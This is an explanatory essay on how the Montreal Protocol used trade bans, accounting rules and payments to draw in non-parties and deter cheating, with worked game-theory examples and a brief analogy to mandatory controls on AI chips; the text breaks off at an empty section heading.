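# Trade bans and cheating under the Montreal Protocol, and what they teach about mandatory AI hardware controls

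## The ozone treaty and the problem of countries that stay out

In the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, a treaty of September 1987, governments agreed to cut, and later end, the production and use of a group of industrial chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, had committed governments to research and cooperation but had not limited any chemical. States that join the Protocol may not trade the chemicals with states that stay outside. On 16 September 2009 the Protocol and the Convention became the first treaties in the history of the United Nations system with universal participation, according to the *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* from the UN Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat, which administers both treaties. But in 2018 atmospheric measurements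 showed that someone was again making CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals.

### What CFCs were for and what they do to ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are cheap to make, do not catch fire, are not poisonous, and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel the contents of aerosol cans, clean electronic parts, degrease metal, and blow the bubbles in plastic foam. CFC-11 had most of these uses, including in both flexible and rigid polyurethane foam. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that in 1987 American industry used a third of the world's CFCs, and that more than $128 billion worth of installed equipment relied on them. Industry representatives argued at the time that no acceptable substitute existed. They turned out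 to be largely wrong, but governments had to decide whether to join the treaty before anyone knew that.

The stability that made CFCs useful also made them destructive. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, showed that CFCs neither break down nor wash out in rain in the lower atmosphere. They drift up instead into the stratosphere, where most of the ozone lies, and there ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. In the simplest version of what follows, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, and the product then meets a loose oxygen atom and gives the chlorine back:

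Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle and destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it.

Ozone absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, the band of ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops and plankton. The OECD estimates that a 1 per cent loss of ozone raises UV-B by 1 to 2 per cent and causes 100,000 to 150,000 extra cases of cataract a year worldwide. By the mid-1990s observers had measured ozone losses of about 5 per cent a decade over the middle and higher latitudes, and a yearly hole over Antarctica that covered 22 million square kilometres in 1995.

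A CFC molecule lasts for decades, and winds mix it through the whole lower atmosphere within a year or two. A tonne of CFC-11 therefore does the same damage whether it escapes in Ohio or in Shandong. This explains most of the treaty's politics, because no country can protect the ozone above its own territory by cutting only its own emissions, and a cut in one country does not help if production rises by the same amount in another.

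### From a halving to a phase-out

Talks on binding limits began in 1981 and moved slowly. The United States had banned CFC propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978 and wanted international controls on particular uses, starting with aerosols. The European Community preferred a ceiling on production capacity. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985 without settling this disagreement. News of the Antarctic ozone hole broke two months later and stirred public opinion. In October 1986 DuPont, the major American producer, announced that it could have substitutes on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Governments signed the Protocol in September 1987.

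The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as printed by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1990), lists eight chemicals as "controlled substances": five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used to fight fires. Each party had to hold its production and consumption of the CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut them to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. A two-thirds majority of parties could have cancelled the cut to 50 per cent, if it also represented two-thirds of consumption.

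Instead, the parties replaced the halving with a full phase-out by 2000 at London in 1990, and moved the end date to an earlier year at Copenhagen in 1992.

| Meeting | Ceiling on CFC production and consumption in developed countries (1986 level = 100) |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100 from July 1989; 80 from July 1993; 50 from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 from January 1995; zero by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 from January 1994; zero from January 1996 |

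So developed countries had until the end of 1995, except for a few uses that the parties agreed were essential, mostly in medicine and laboratories.

Article 5 of the protocol lets a developing country delay compliance by ten years if its consumption of the original eight chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined or at some later point before 1999. The current wording, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, counts those ten years from the London schedule rather than the faster Copenhagen one, so the deadline for CFCs was 2010 instead of the end of 2005. According to the OECD, the negotiators reasoned that the delay would ease the cost of switching to more expensive substitutes and do little extra harm, since Article 5 parties by definition used little.

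In the meantime, the treaty let producers in developed countries exceed their own ceilings, at first by 10 and later by 15 per cent of their 1986 output, to meet what it calls the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 parties. This was meant to keep those countries supplied without encouraging them to build new CFC plants. The consolidated text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) reduces the allowance in steps from 2003 and ends it in 2010. Because every producing country was in the treaty, no one could lawfully make CFC-11 for blowing foam from that year on.

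### What the treaty counts

The ceilings apply to two quantities, and both have meanings narrower than the everyday words. In the version now in force,

production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

consumption = production + imports − exports

A feedstock is a controlled substance that a factory uses up in making another chemical. The most important example here is carbon tetrachloride, which destroys ozone and is also the raw material for CFCs. Under the 1987 text, a party could subtract from its production only what it had destroyed by approved methods. The amended text, printed in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), also lets it subtract feedstock. The deduction makes sense because a molecule that has become part of something else cannot reach the stratosphere. But a factory can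 still legally make large amounts of a controlled substance, so long as all of it goes into another product.

If a country makes 100 tonnes of a chemical in a year, destroys 5 and uses 15 as feedstock, its production counts as 80 tonnes. If it also imports 10 tonnes and exports 30, its consumption is 60 tonnes. For the five CFCs, each party calculates combined totals, multiplying the tonnage of each by its ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much ozone a tonne destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The 1987 list gives CFC-11 a value of 1.0 and CFC-115 a value of 0.6. Because the ceilings applied to the combined totals, a country could replace the easiest CFCs first and leave the harder ones until later, which lowered the cost of meeting any ceiling.

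Limiting either production or consumption would cap the same world total if every country accepted the limit, because imports and exports cancel worldwide. The two limits differ in who bears the cut. If the treaty had limited only production, the countries with CFC plants would have controlled a shrinking supply and could have served their own customers first. An importing country that had made no CFCs in 1986 would have had a production ceiling of zero and no way to make up the shortage. If the treaty had limited only consumption, a producing country could have kept its plants busy with exports, taking markets from its rivals or selling to countries outside the treaty. According to the OECD, negotiators concluded after strong debate that controlling both was most equitable because it avoided giving any one region a commercial advantage.

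Neither quantity measures emissions. A party counts CFC-11 in the year a plant makes it, whatever happens to it afterwards, and the definition of a controlled substance excludes chemical already inside a manufactured product. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Implications of Becoming or Not Becoming a Party* (2000), a guide for governments that had not yet joined, explains that annual reports cover only bulk chemicals, not the contents of refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. A foam panel in a wall releases its CFC-11 slowly over decades, and faster when a wrecking crew breaks it up. The stock of chemical still held in foam or equipment is called a bank. Because of banks, CFC-11 keeps entering the air long after lawful production has stopped, so anyone inferring illegal production from measurements of the air must first estimate how much the old foam is releasing.

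### Adjustments and amendments

The parties have two ways to change the rules, and they differ in whom the change binds.

An adjustment changes the amounts or dates for chemicals that the treaty already covers. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they could not reach it, the 1987 text allowed a two-thirds majority to decide, provided that those parties accounted for at least half of total consumption. The London meeting replaced the consumption requirement with a majority among the Article 5 parties and another among the rest, which gave each group a veto. The OECD reports that the parties have always acted by consensus. An adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including any that preferred the old schedule, without ratification by national parliaments.

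Adding a new chemical or a new article takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Ratification was slow. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, 116 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990, and only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. The trade rules treat a country that has not accepted the controls on a substance as a non-party for that substance, so a state could be a party for one chemical and a non-party for another.

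The parties tightened the limit on CFC-11 from a 50 per cent cut to a full phase-out entirely by adjustment. A country that had joined to accept the 50 per cent cut was therefore committed to the phase-out as well, without a second decision at home. This gave a meeting of diplomats considerable power, which may have made some governments warier of joining. Adjustment also meant that the central ban did not have to wait for ratifications, whereas the controls on carbon tetrachloride, introduced by the London Amendment, did.

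### Staying out and cheating

A country that stays out of an ozone treaty gets the same ozone layer as the countries that pay to protect it, which gives its government a reason to wait and let others go first. An outsider can also undo some of the parties' cuts. If the parties close their CFC plants while customers at home or abroad still want the chemical, a firm in a non-party can open a plant and sell to them. This shift of a restricted activity to countries that the restriction does not bind is called leakage. If the parties cut production by 100,000 tonnes a year and a non-party starts making 60,000, world production falls by only 40,000 tonnes. The parties have still borne the cost of the full cut, and the non-party has gained an industry with an interest in staying out.

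The negotiators' main answer to the problem of countries staying out was a ban on trade with non-parties. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the ban was meant to encourage countries to join and to stop production from moving to those that did not. In 1990 the parties added a Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' agreed costs of compliance.

A country that has joined can still cheat, or fail to stop its own firms from cheating. The temptation grows during a phase-out, because the chemical becomes scarce while much of the equipment that needs it is still running. By 2000 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat was describing a growing illegal trade, which it attributed to users who wanted to avoid the cost of replacing their machinery. A ban on trade with outsiders does not address this, since the offender is a party and other parties may trade with it. The treaty also relies on figures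 from the governments themselves, which will not include a plant that a government has not found or does not wish to find; the new CFC-11 was discovered through measurements of the air.

Proposals for mandatory AI hardware controls face the same two problems. A hardware mandate legally requires AI chips above some level of capability to contain certified controls. A country that refuses to adopt one could make or buy chips without the controls and attract developers who want such chips. A country that does adopt one could still let its own firms build chips without the controls in secret.

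## Drafting a trade ban against non-parties

Article 4 of the Protocol contains the rules on trade with countries outside it. The drafters had to decide how far a ban should reach, because a non-party could sell CFCs in drums or inside refrigerators, export circuit boards that were cleaned with CFCs but didn't contain any, or buy the machinery for its own CFC plant. They dealt with each of these, though some much more strictly than others. UNEP's *Article 4* has eight paragraphs in the 1987 wording and ten in the current one. Several have grown long because the parties added a clause for each new group of chemicals.

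| Paragraph and subject | 1987 text | Present text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imports of controlled substances from non-parties | Ban within a year of the treaty's entry into force | Ban from January 1990 for the original CFCs and halons, later for other chemicals |
| 2. Exports of controlled substances to non-parties | Ban from January 1993, for Article 5 parties only | Ban from January 1993, for all parties |
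| 3. Imports of products containing them | Ban after the parties agree a list | Same, with more lists planned for later chemicals |
| 4. Imports of products made with them but not containing them | Parties to decide whether a ban is feasible | Same |
| 5. Exports of technology for making or using them | Duty to discourage | Duty to discourage "to the fullest practicable extent" |
| 6. Subsidies for exports that help non-parties make them | No new ones | Same |
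| 7. Equipment for recycling, destruction or substitutes | Exempt from paragraphs 5 and 6 | Same |
| 8. Non-parties in full compliance | Parties may allow imports from them | Parties may allow imports and exports |
| 9. States that have not accepted the controls on a substance | No rule | Non-parties for that substance |

Paragraph 10 only obliged the parties to consider, by 1996, extending the article to two further groups of chemicals.

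### The chemicals themselves

The import ban closes the parties' markets to producers outside the treaty. It covers chemicals in bulk, whether pure or mixed. The definition in the treaty text from the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office excludes chemicals in manufactured products, other than containers for transport and storage. The ban therefore applies to a steel cylinder of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, but not to a refrigerator charged with it.

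Some parties were slow to implement the ban. When a working group met in Nairobi in December 1990, eleven months after the ban should have started, most of the parties present had implemented it or taken steps to do so, according to UNEP's *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1990). The group urged the others to do the same. It also discussed two possible ways around the ban. It concluded that a free-trade zone remains under the jurisdiction of the country around it, so a party could not escape its duties there. Transshipment, in which goods pass through a third country on their way to the buyer, was harder to resolve. One representative wanted to treat the exporter as the country of origin and the importer as the final destination. Another replied that in practice both were hard to identify for such cargo, and the group referred the matter to experts on data reporting.

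The export ban began three years after the import ban and originally bound only Article 5 parties, so the United States and the European Community could have kept selling CFCs to non-parties. A separate rule on how a party counted those sales probably explains this odd arrangement.

### The accounting rule of 1993

From 1993, the OECD explains, a party calculating its consumption could no longer subtract what it exported to non-parties.

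Suppose that a country has a consumption limit of 80 tonnes. It makes 100 tonnes, imports nothing and exports 30 tonnes, all to non-parties. Under the old method,

consumption = 100 + 0 − 30 = 70

and the country is 10 tonnes below its limit. Under the new one,

consumption = 100 + 0 − 0 = 100

and it is 20 tonnes above, although its factories and customers have changed nothing. If it wants to keep exporting 30 tonnes, it has to cut production to 80, which leaves 50 for users at home instead of 70. Every tonne sold to a non-party now takes a tonne from what the country may use itself. But if those customers join the treaty, the 30 tonnes count as exports again and consumption falls back to 70. According to the OECD, the rule was meant to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join.

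The country must also meet a separate limit on production. A country that made 125 tonnes in 1986 and consumed 100 would have had a production limit of 100 tonnes and a consumption limit of 80 when the original schedule reached 80 per cent. Making 100 tonnes would have met the production limit, and only the accounting rule would have put the country in breach. The 1987 text in EUR-Lex's *Montreal Protocol* allowed some extra production, but not for customers outside the treaty.

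The accounting rule would hardly have restrained Article 5 parties, which did not yet have to meet the ceilings. This is probably why the drafters banned those parties outright from exporting to non-parties and relied on the accounting rule for the others. The London Amendment of 1990 extended the export ban to all parties. After that, the accounting rule applied to few exports from parties that had accepted the amendment.

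### Products that contain CFCs

A ban on bulk chemicals alone would have let a non-party put its CFCs into refrigerators and sell those instead. Paragraph 3 therefore gave the parties three years to agree on a list of products containing CFCs or halons. Once the list took effect, each party had a year to ban imports of those products from non-parties, unless it had formally objected to the list.

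The Nairobi working group did much of the drafting. Its comprehensive list ran to several pages and included vending machines, car dashboards, shaving cream, party noise makers and armoured combat vehicles. Some of these were hard to tell apart from versions without CFCs, and in others the chemical was difficult to detect. The group recommended choosing products by the quantity of CFCs and halons traded in them and by how easily officials could identify the product and test its contents. Its short list had only five entries:

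- air conditioning for cars and trucks
- refrigeration appliances
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers

The final list, which became Annex D of the Protocol, is close to this. The parties extended the refrigeration entry to air conditioners and heat pumps, and added pre-polymers, which are used to make plastic foam. Annex D took effect in May 1992, so parties that had not objected had until May 1993 to introduce the ban.

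The group left out refrigerators and other equipment designed for CFCs but shipped empty. It concluded that restricting these would require a change to the treaty, since they contained no controlled substance when they crossed the border. A factory in a non-party could still sell such a refrigerator to a buyer in a party country, who would fill it after delivery. This loophole was limited because the buyer had to use CFCs from the party's own shrinking supply. The group also left out flexible foam for cushions, which it classed as made with CFCs but not containing them, presumably because the gas escapes soon after manufacture.

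The parties planned similar lists for chemicals added later, such as carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform, but never drew them up. According to the OECD, the lists would have brought little benefit because the chemicals were due to be phased out before a ban on the products could begin, and the main producing countries had by then joined the protocol.

Article 4 has no matching ban on exporting these products. In 1997 African governments proposed export controls because shipments of goods such as used refrigerators were prolonging their countries' dependence on outdated technology. The parties adopted only a recommendation.

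### Products made with CFCs

In 1987 manufacturers used CFCs to make a huge range of goods that contained none when they were sold. Electronics firms cleaned components with them, and food companies used them for flash freezing. Under paragraph 4, the parties had until January 1994 to decide whether they could ban or restrict imports of such goods from non-parties. These restrictions would have threatened much more trade than a ban on the chemicals themselves, and exporters outside the treaty faced that possibility for several years.

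Customs officers would have struggled to tell whether a product had been made with CFCs. Solvents evaporate in the factory, so a circuit board cleaned with CFCs may be indistinguishable from one cleaned with water. The parties' expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, examined the problem in 1993. According to the OECD's summary of its report, laboratories could find traces of CFCs in some products, but only at very high cost, and could find nothing in others, including electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Each item also accounted for very little CFC, and the range of goods to test was enormous. The panel concluded that the cost of detection greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer.

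The parties accepted this advice at their 1993 meeting in Bangkok. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they found a ban or restriction "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the question regularly. Paragraph 4 is still in the treaty, so they could in principle return to it, although the OECD thought this unlikely.

An importing country could have asked for a certificate about the manufacturing process instead of testing the goods. But the certificate would have come from a factory in a country that had accepted no duties under the treaty, and customs officers would have had little to check it against. The Nairobi group also heard that restrictions on such goods might be hard to justify under trade law if no one could reliably determine which goods they covered.

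The same problem came up with methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil, grain stores and ships' holds. A treated crop may carry a trace of it or none, so an inspector has practically no way to tell whether anyone used it. When the parties extended the trade bans to methyl bromide in 1997, they covered the chemical, including cans and cylinders of it, but not the crops.

### Technology and subsidies

A country that cannot buy CFCs abroad may decide to make its own. Paragraphs 5 and 6 were meant to make this harder, but they are much weaker than the bans on the chemicals, because parties need only discourage exports of technology for producing or using controlled substances. The present wording, "to the fullest practicable extent", requires more effort than the 1987 text, but a government can still argue that a measure was impracticable. A country is not in breach merely because one of its engineering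 firms sells a CFC plant to a non-party.

The rule on public money is firmer. A party must not provide new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports of products, equipment, plants or technology that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Since large industrial exports often depend on official credit or insurance, this could stop a project that the duty to discourage would not. The rule covers only new support, so existing programmes can continue. Under paragraph 7, neither rule applies to equipment that helps to contain, recover, recycle or destroy the chemicals, or to develop substitutes, so parties could still help non-parties give up CFCs.

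Governments seem to have found these duties harder to carry out than the import ban. At Nairobi, a few representatives said their governments had implemented paragraphs 5 and 6, while others reported concern or difficulty. The group asked the Secretariat to find out what the difficulties were.

### States that reject an amendment

The 1987 text did not have to deal with amendments. Once the parties began to add chemicals, a member that refused the new controls would have kept its right to trade in those chemicals with parties that were cutting them. Paragraph 9 prevents this by treating such a member as a non-party for any substance whose control measures "in effect" it has not accepted. A state that ratified the Protocol but not the London Amendment could trade CFC-11 with other parties, but from August 1993 it could not trade carbon tetrachloride with parties that had accepted the amendment.

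The wording caused trouble with HCFCs, which are less damaging substitutes for CFCs. The parties had limited HCFC consumption in the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 and HCFC production in the Beijing Amendment of 1999. It was unclear whether a state that had accepted only the consumption limits counted as a party for HCFCs, and how to treat developing countries (Article 5 states), which would face no HCFC limits until 2016. The trade bans were due to start in January 2004, so the parties agreed by consensus on a single reading in UNEP's *Decision XV/3*. Article 5 states would not count as non-parties before 2016. Any other state had to accept both amendments to count as a party, but one that promised to ratify, certified its compliance and sent data by 31 March 2004 could keep trading until the parties' meeting ended in December 2005. The parties later annulled the exemption for Article 5 states.

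The phrase "control measures in effect" worked as long as a single amendment introduced all the controls on a chemical at once. It became ambiguous when the parties spread those controls over two amendments and two timetables.

### Non-parties that comply

Paragraph 8 allows trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that the state fully complies with the control measures and with Article 4, and if the state has submitted data to show this. Complying with Article 4 means refusing trade with other non-parties. Otherwise a company could buy CFCs from a non-complying country and sell them to the parties through the exempt one.

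Colombia was an early beneficiary. In 1992 it had not yet become a party, but it had sent the required data, and UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* gave it an exemption that ran from January 1993 until the Protocol and the London Amendment entered into force for it. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, adopted at the same meeting, any other non-party that declared full compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993 could be provisionally exempt from the export bans until the parties met again later that year.

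At that later meeting, the parties adopted UNEP's *Decision V/3*, which extended the exemption only for Jordan, Malta, Poland and Turkey, which had asked for more time to ratify the London Amendment. The extension lasted one year and required the four countries to submit figures for 1993. The parties also instructed the Secretariat to tell the non-parties that had reported data under the offer that the trade restrictions applied to all non-parties.

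Later exemptions concerned the Beijing Amendment. In 2005 the parties exempted Belgium, Poland and Portugal, whose ratifications were under way but late. The exemption, in UNEP's *Decision XVII/3*, ran from 17 December 2005 until the end of the next meeting. UNEP's *Decision XVII/4* dealt with Tajikistan, which was in the same position. In 2012 UNEP's *Decision XXIV/2* dealt with Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua. Bahrain deposited its ratification in September 2013, according to United Nations treaty records.

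The parties mostly used paragraph 8 to give slow legislatures more time. It did not become a permanent alternative to membership, and the short expiry dates kept up the pressure to ratify.

Taiwan could not ratify the Protocol however well it complied, because only states and regional economic organisations can join and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. None of the decisions listed in UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* has Taiwan in its title. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 6 March 2006* (2006) lifted the EU's restrictions on trade with non-parties for Taiwan. The Commission did so because it found that the "separate customs territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu" fully complied with the Protocol and had sent its data to the Ozone Secretariat. It also noted that Taiwan was an important trading partner.

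The Commission applied the tests of paragraph 8 but made the finding itself, under an EU regulation, whereas the treaty leaves that finding to a meeting of the parties. This was a practical solution to a gap in the drafting. Paragraph 8 refers only to a "State", so it does not clearly cover a territory whose statehood is in dispute.

### The objection from trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, appears to forbid much of what Article 4 requires. If a WTO member gives an advantage to a product from one country, it must give the same advantage to the "like product" from every other member. CFC-11 from a non-party is chemically identical to CFC-11 from a party, so banning only the non-party's looks like discrimination between like products. GATT also generally prohibits import and export bans.

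The reply relies on the general exceptions in GATT's Article XX, which allow members to take measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. The exceptions also allow measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, provided that members restrict their own production or consumption too. The OECD lists the features of the Protocol that would count in its favour: ozone loss harms health, the ozone layer is exhaustible, scientific and economic assessments support the controls, and the parties were also cutting their own production and consumption.

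A measure under these exceptions must still avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail. Paragraph 8 matters most here because it lets a non-party that applies the controls qualify for trade. A party can therefore argue that it distinguishes between countries by what they do about ozone, not by which treaties they have signed.

The argument is good but open to challenge. A compliant country remains under the ban until a meeting of the parties decides in its favour, and Taiwan could not count on such a decision. The EU had a particular reason to avoid a dispute with Taiwan, which had been a WTO member since 2002 under the same long name that the Commission used. A complainant could also have argued that the ban was not "necessary", since earlier trade panels had refused to call a measure necessary if a less restrictive one was reasonably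 available, and that paying countries to join was such a measure. The parties could have answered that they used both measures, and that payment alone would not have stopped producers from moving abroad.

The Nairobi group concluded in 1990 that the bans on the chemicals did not appear to conflict with GATT. It found no specific conflict over the paragraphs on products either, but warned that implementing them might raise problems. No dispute had tested these views by 1997. In a report that year, the OECD attributed this partly to politics, since few governments would want to challenge a treaty that almost all of them had signed.

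### The trade clause for HFCs

The parties used Article 4 again in the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses. They do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. In the text printed in FCDO's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), each party must ban HFC imports from non-parties and HFC exports to them. The amendment also extends the paragraphs on technology and subsidies to HFCs, but does not provide for a list of products containing them.

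The limits on HFCs and the trade rules start at different times. The amendment as a whole needed 20 ratifications and entered into force on 1 January 2019. Its changes to Article 4 enter into force on 1 January 2033 if at least 70 parties have ratified by then. Otherwise, they take effect 90 days after the seventieth ratification.

The long delay may be partly due to the earlier confusion over HCFCs. The Kigali schedules require one group of developing countries to cut to 90 per cent of their baseline from 2029, and a second group to do so from 2032. Both groups will have limits in effect by 2033, so a developing country that has rejected the amendment cannot then argue that countries like it face no controls yet. Until then, Article 4 does not stop a party from trading HFCs with a state that has refused to limit them.

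## Why the threat of exclusion could be believed

A country that refuses to trade with an outsider loses customers and suppliers of its own. Governments outside the Protocol could therefore have doubted that the parties would keep to their ban, in which case it would have given them no reason to join. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett says that such a threat must hurt outsiders enough that they would rather join, and that members must still prefer to carry it out if an outsider ignores it. He doubts that trade sanctions would meet both conditions for most environmental problems, but thinks that the Protocol's did.

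### The cost of punishing

The two conditions conflict. If staying out saves a country a lot of money, only a harsh punishment will bring it in, and harsher punishments usually cost more for the countries that impose them. Barrett concludes from this that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would bring the largest gains.

A more hopeful result from game theory is that if countries deal with each other indefinitely and care enough about the future, the fear of later punishment can in principle sustain almost any agreement. Barrett replies that this assumes countries cannot renegotiate, but treaty parties do so all the time. Once a country has defected, the others may do better by striking a new bargain than by continuing to punish it.

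The Protocol's ban was different because leakage gave the parties as a group a reason to enforce it, even though leakage discouraged any one country from acting alone. A party that kept trading with a non-party risked losing both business and some of the benefit of its own cuts, and stopping that trade prevented part of the loss.

A threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives an example from the WTO. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and kept them after losing a case the European Union brought. The EU then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. Barrett says the Protocol's restrictions likewise "have not been imposed". This is too strong, because most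 parties had put the import ban into effect by the end of 1990, when many countries were still outside the Protocol. The claim is true only of the final outcome, when no country was left outside to punish.

The same reasoning applies to members that break the rules. The worst breach Barrett considers is for a member to behave as if it had never joined, so a punishment that stops countries from leaving should also stop smaller breaches. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and Barrett reports that the hint worked. But this reasoning holds only if the other parties know about the breach, so the threat of a trade ban does little to deter a producer who expects to go undetected.

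### Ten countries deciding whether to join

A small example shows how a ban changes the decision to join. It simplifies the model in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019).

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each one that joins the treaty bears a cost of 6 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. An open trade link between two countries is worth 1 to each. Each country that joins creates a total benefit of 20, far more than the cost of 6, but it receives only 2 of that. Without a trade ban, it therefore loses 4 by joining, whatever the others do, so all ten stay out.

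Now suppose that members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If *k* other countries have joined, the remaining country compares two payoffs:

joining: 2(*k* + 1) − 6 + *k* = 3*k* − 4

staying out: 2*k* + (9 − *k*) = *k* + 9

The gain from joining is the difference, 2*k* − 13.

| Other members | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Gain from joining | Gain with a payment of 4 |
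|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 9 | −13 | −9 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | −5 | −1 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 | −3 | 1 |
| 6 | 14 | 15 | −1 | 3 |
| 7 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 23 | 18 | 5 | 9 |

A country does better by joining once seven others are in. Economists call such a threshold a tipping point, and Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft* has a chapter on "Tipping Treaties". Two outcomes are stable. If all ten countries are in, each gets 23, and a country that left would get 18. If all ten are out, each gets 9 and would fall to −4 by joining alone.

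Everyone prefers the first outcome, but aiming for it is risky. If a country thought that any number of other members from zero to nine was equally likely, it would expect to lose 4 by joining. Barrett and Dannenberg find a similar problem when outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs. They find that, at best, linking trade to a common benefit creates a good outcome that countries may fail to reach.

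A payment of 4 to each joiner lowers the threshold from seven to five. The payment covers the country's whole net loss from joining, so its choice depends only on which group offers more trading partners. If five existing members shared the payment, each would spend 0.8 and receive 2 from the newcomer's cuts, plus 1 from the reopened trade link. Each would still prefer that the other four paid. Barrett argues that the Protocol's own payments similarly changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their emissions to getting them to pay poor countries to cut theirs.

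He also thinks that payments made the ban fairer. Some countries may cause damage but have little interest in preventing it, and a sanction alone could force them into a treaty that left them worse off than no treaty. Barrett (2009) writes in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that payments ensure that developing countries do not lose by joining, and the ban ensures that they lose by staying out.

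### When members would close the border

In the example so far, members obey the ban by assumption. A member loses 1 for each link it closes, so it will want to close a link only if it would lose more than 1 to leakage by keeping trade with the outsider open.

This condition would be hard to meet if leakage did only environmental harm. One country's cuts are worth 2 to each of the others, so trade across a single link would have to undo more than half of those cuts. But members also lose sales and jobs when production moves abroad, which makes the condition easier to meet. From 1993 the treaty's accounting rule also penalized parties that exported to non-parties.

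The example also shows why harsher punishments are less credible. Suppose that joining costs 15 instead of 6. All ten countries would still be better off together, with 14 each instead of 9. But a country that left would get 18, because it would save 15 and lose only 2 in benefits and 9 in trade. Each trade link would have to be worth more than 13/9, or about 1.44, to keep that country from leaving. Members could increase the punishment by banning trade in more goods, such as steel or wine, but they would also lose more trade themselves. They would get no matching reduction in leakage, because refusing an outsider's wine does nothing to stop CFC production from moving there.

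*Trade sanctions and green trade liberalization* (2010) reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which countries choose both their tariffs and their environmental policies. In this model, the threat of a punitive tariff works without being carried out when the required standards are not too strict relative to the damage from pollution.

### Starting above the threshold

A ban among a handful of countries would have isolated the members more than the outsiders. Article 16 of the Protocol reduced this danger by preventing the treaty from entering into force until at least eleven states or regional organisations, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The earliest possible date was 1 January 1989.

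In the ten-country example, a similar clause might delay both the cuts and the ban until eight countries have ratified. Ratifying early is then safe, because no country has to make cuts or lose trade if the eighth ratification never comes. If it comes, each member gets 17 instead of 9, and none gains by leaving, since each has seven fellow members. The two countries still outside would gain 3 by joining, so they join too.

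The requirement that ratifying countries account for two-thirds of world CFC consumption mattered more than the requirement that there be eleven of them. Eleven small countries could have ratified without forming a bloc that others would mind being shut out of. American industry used about a third of the world's CFCs, so all the other countries together could barely have reached two-thirds. The import ban was due a year after the treaty took effect, so a government could wait for the treaty to start and still join before losing any trade.

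The treaty met its conditions in time. Benedick (1999), the chief American negotiator, notes that only 24 countries signed the Protocol at first but it was in force within 15 months.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested a comparable rule in a laboratory, where players voted on whether to link trade to contributions to a common benefit. In one version, a single vote in favour linked them for the whole group. In the other, the link took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it. Groups tried linking less often under the majority rule, but they coordinated more successfully when they did and ended up better off overall. This supports the logic of Article 16, although the players were told their payoffs, while governments in 1987 had to guess what substitutes would cost.

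Such a clause has much less effect without a trade ban. If eight of the ten countries joined and trade stayed open, each member would get 19 and each outsider 25. Neither outsider would gain by joining, and every country would prefer to be one of the two outsiders. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries, also made its obligations depend on enough ratifications, but it had no trade ban. By November 1999, nearly two years after its adoption, Benedick counted 16 ratifications, mostly from small island states.

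### Large outsiders and trade among outsiders

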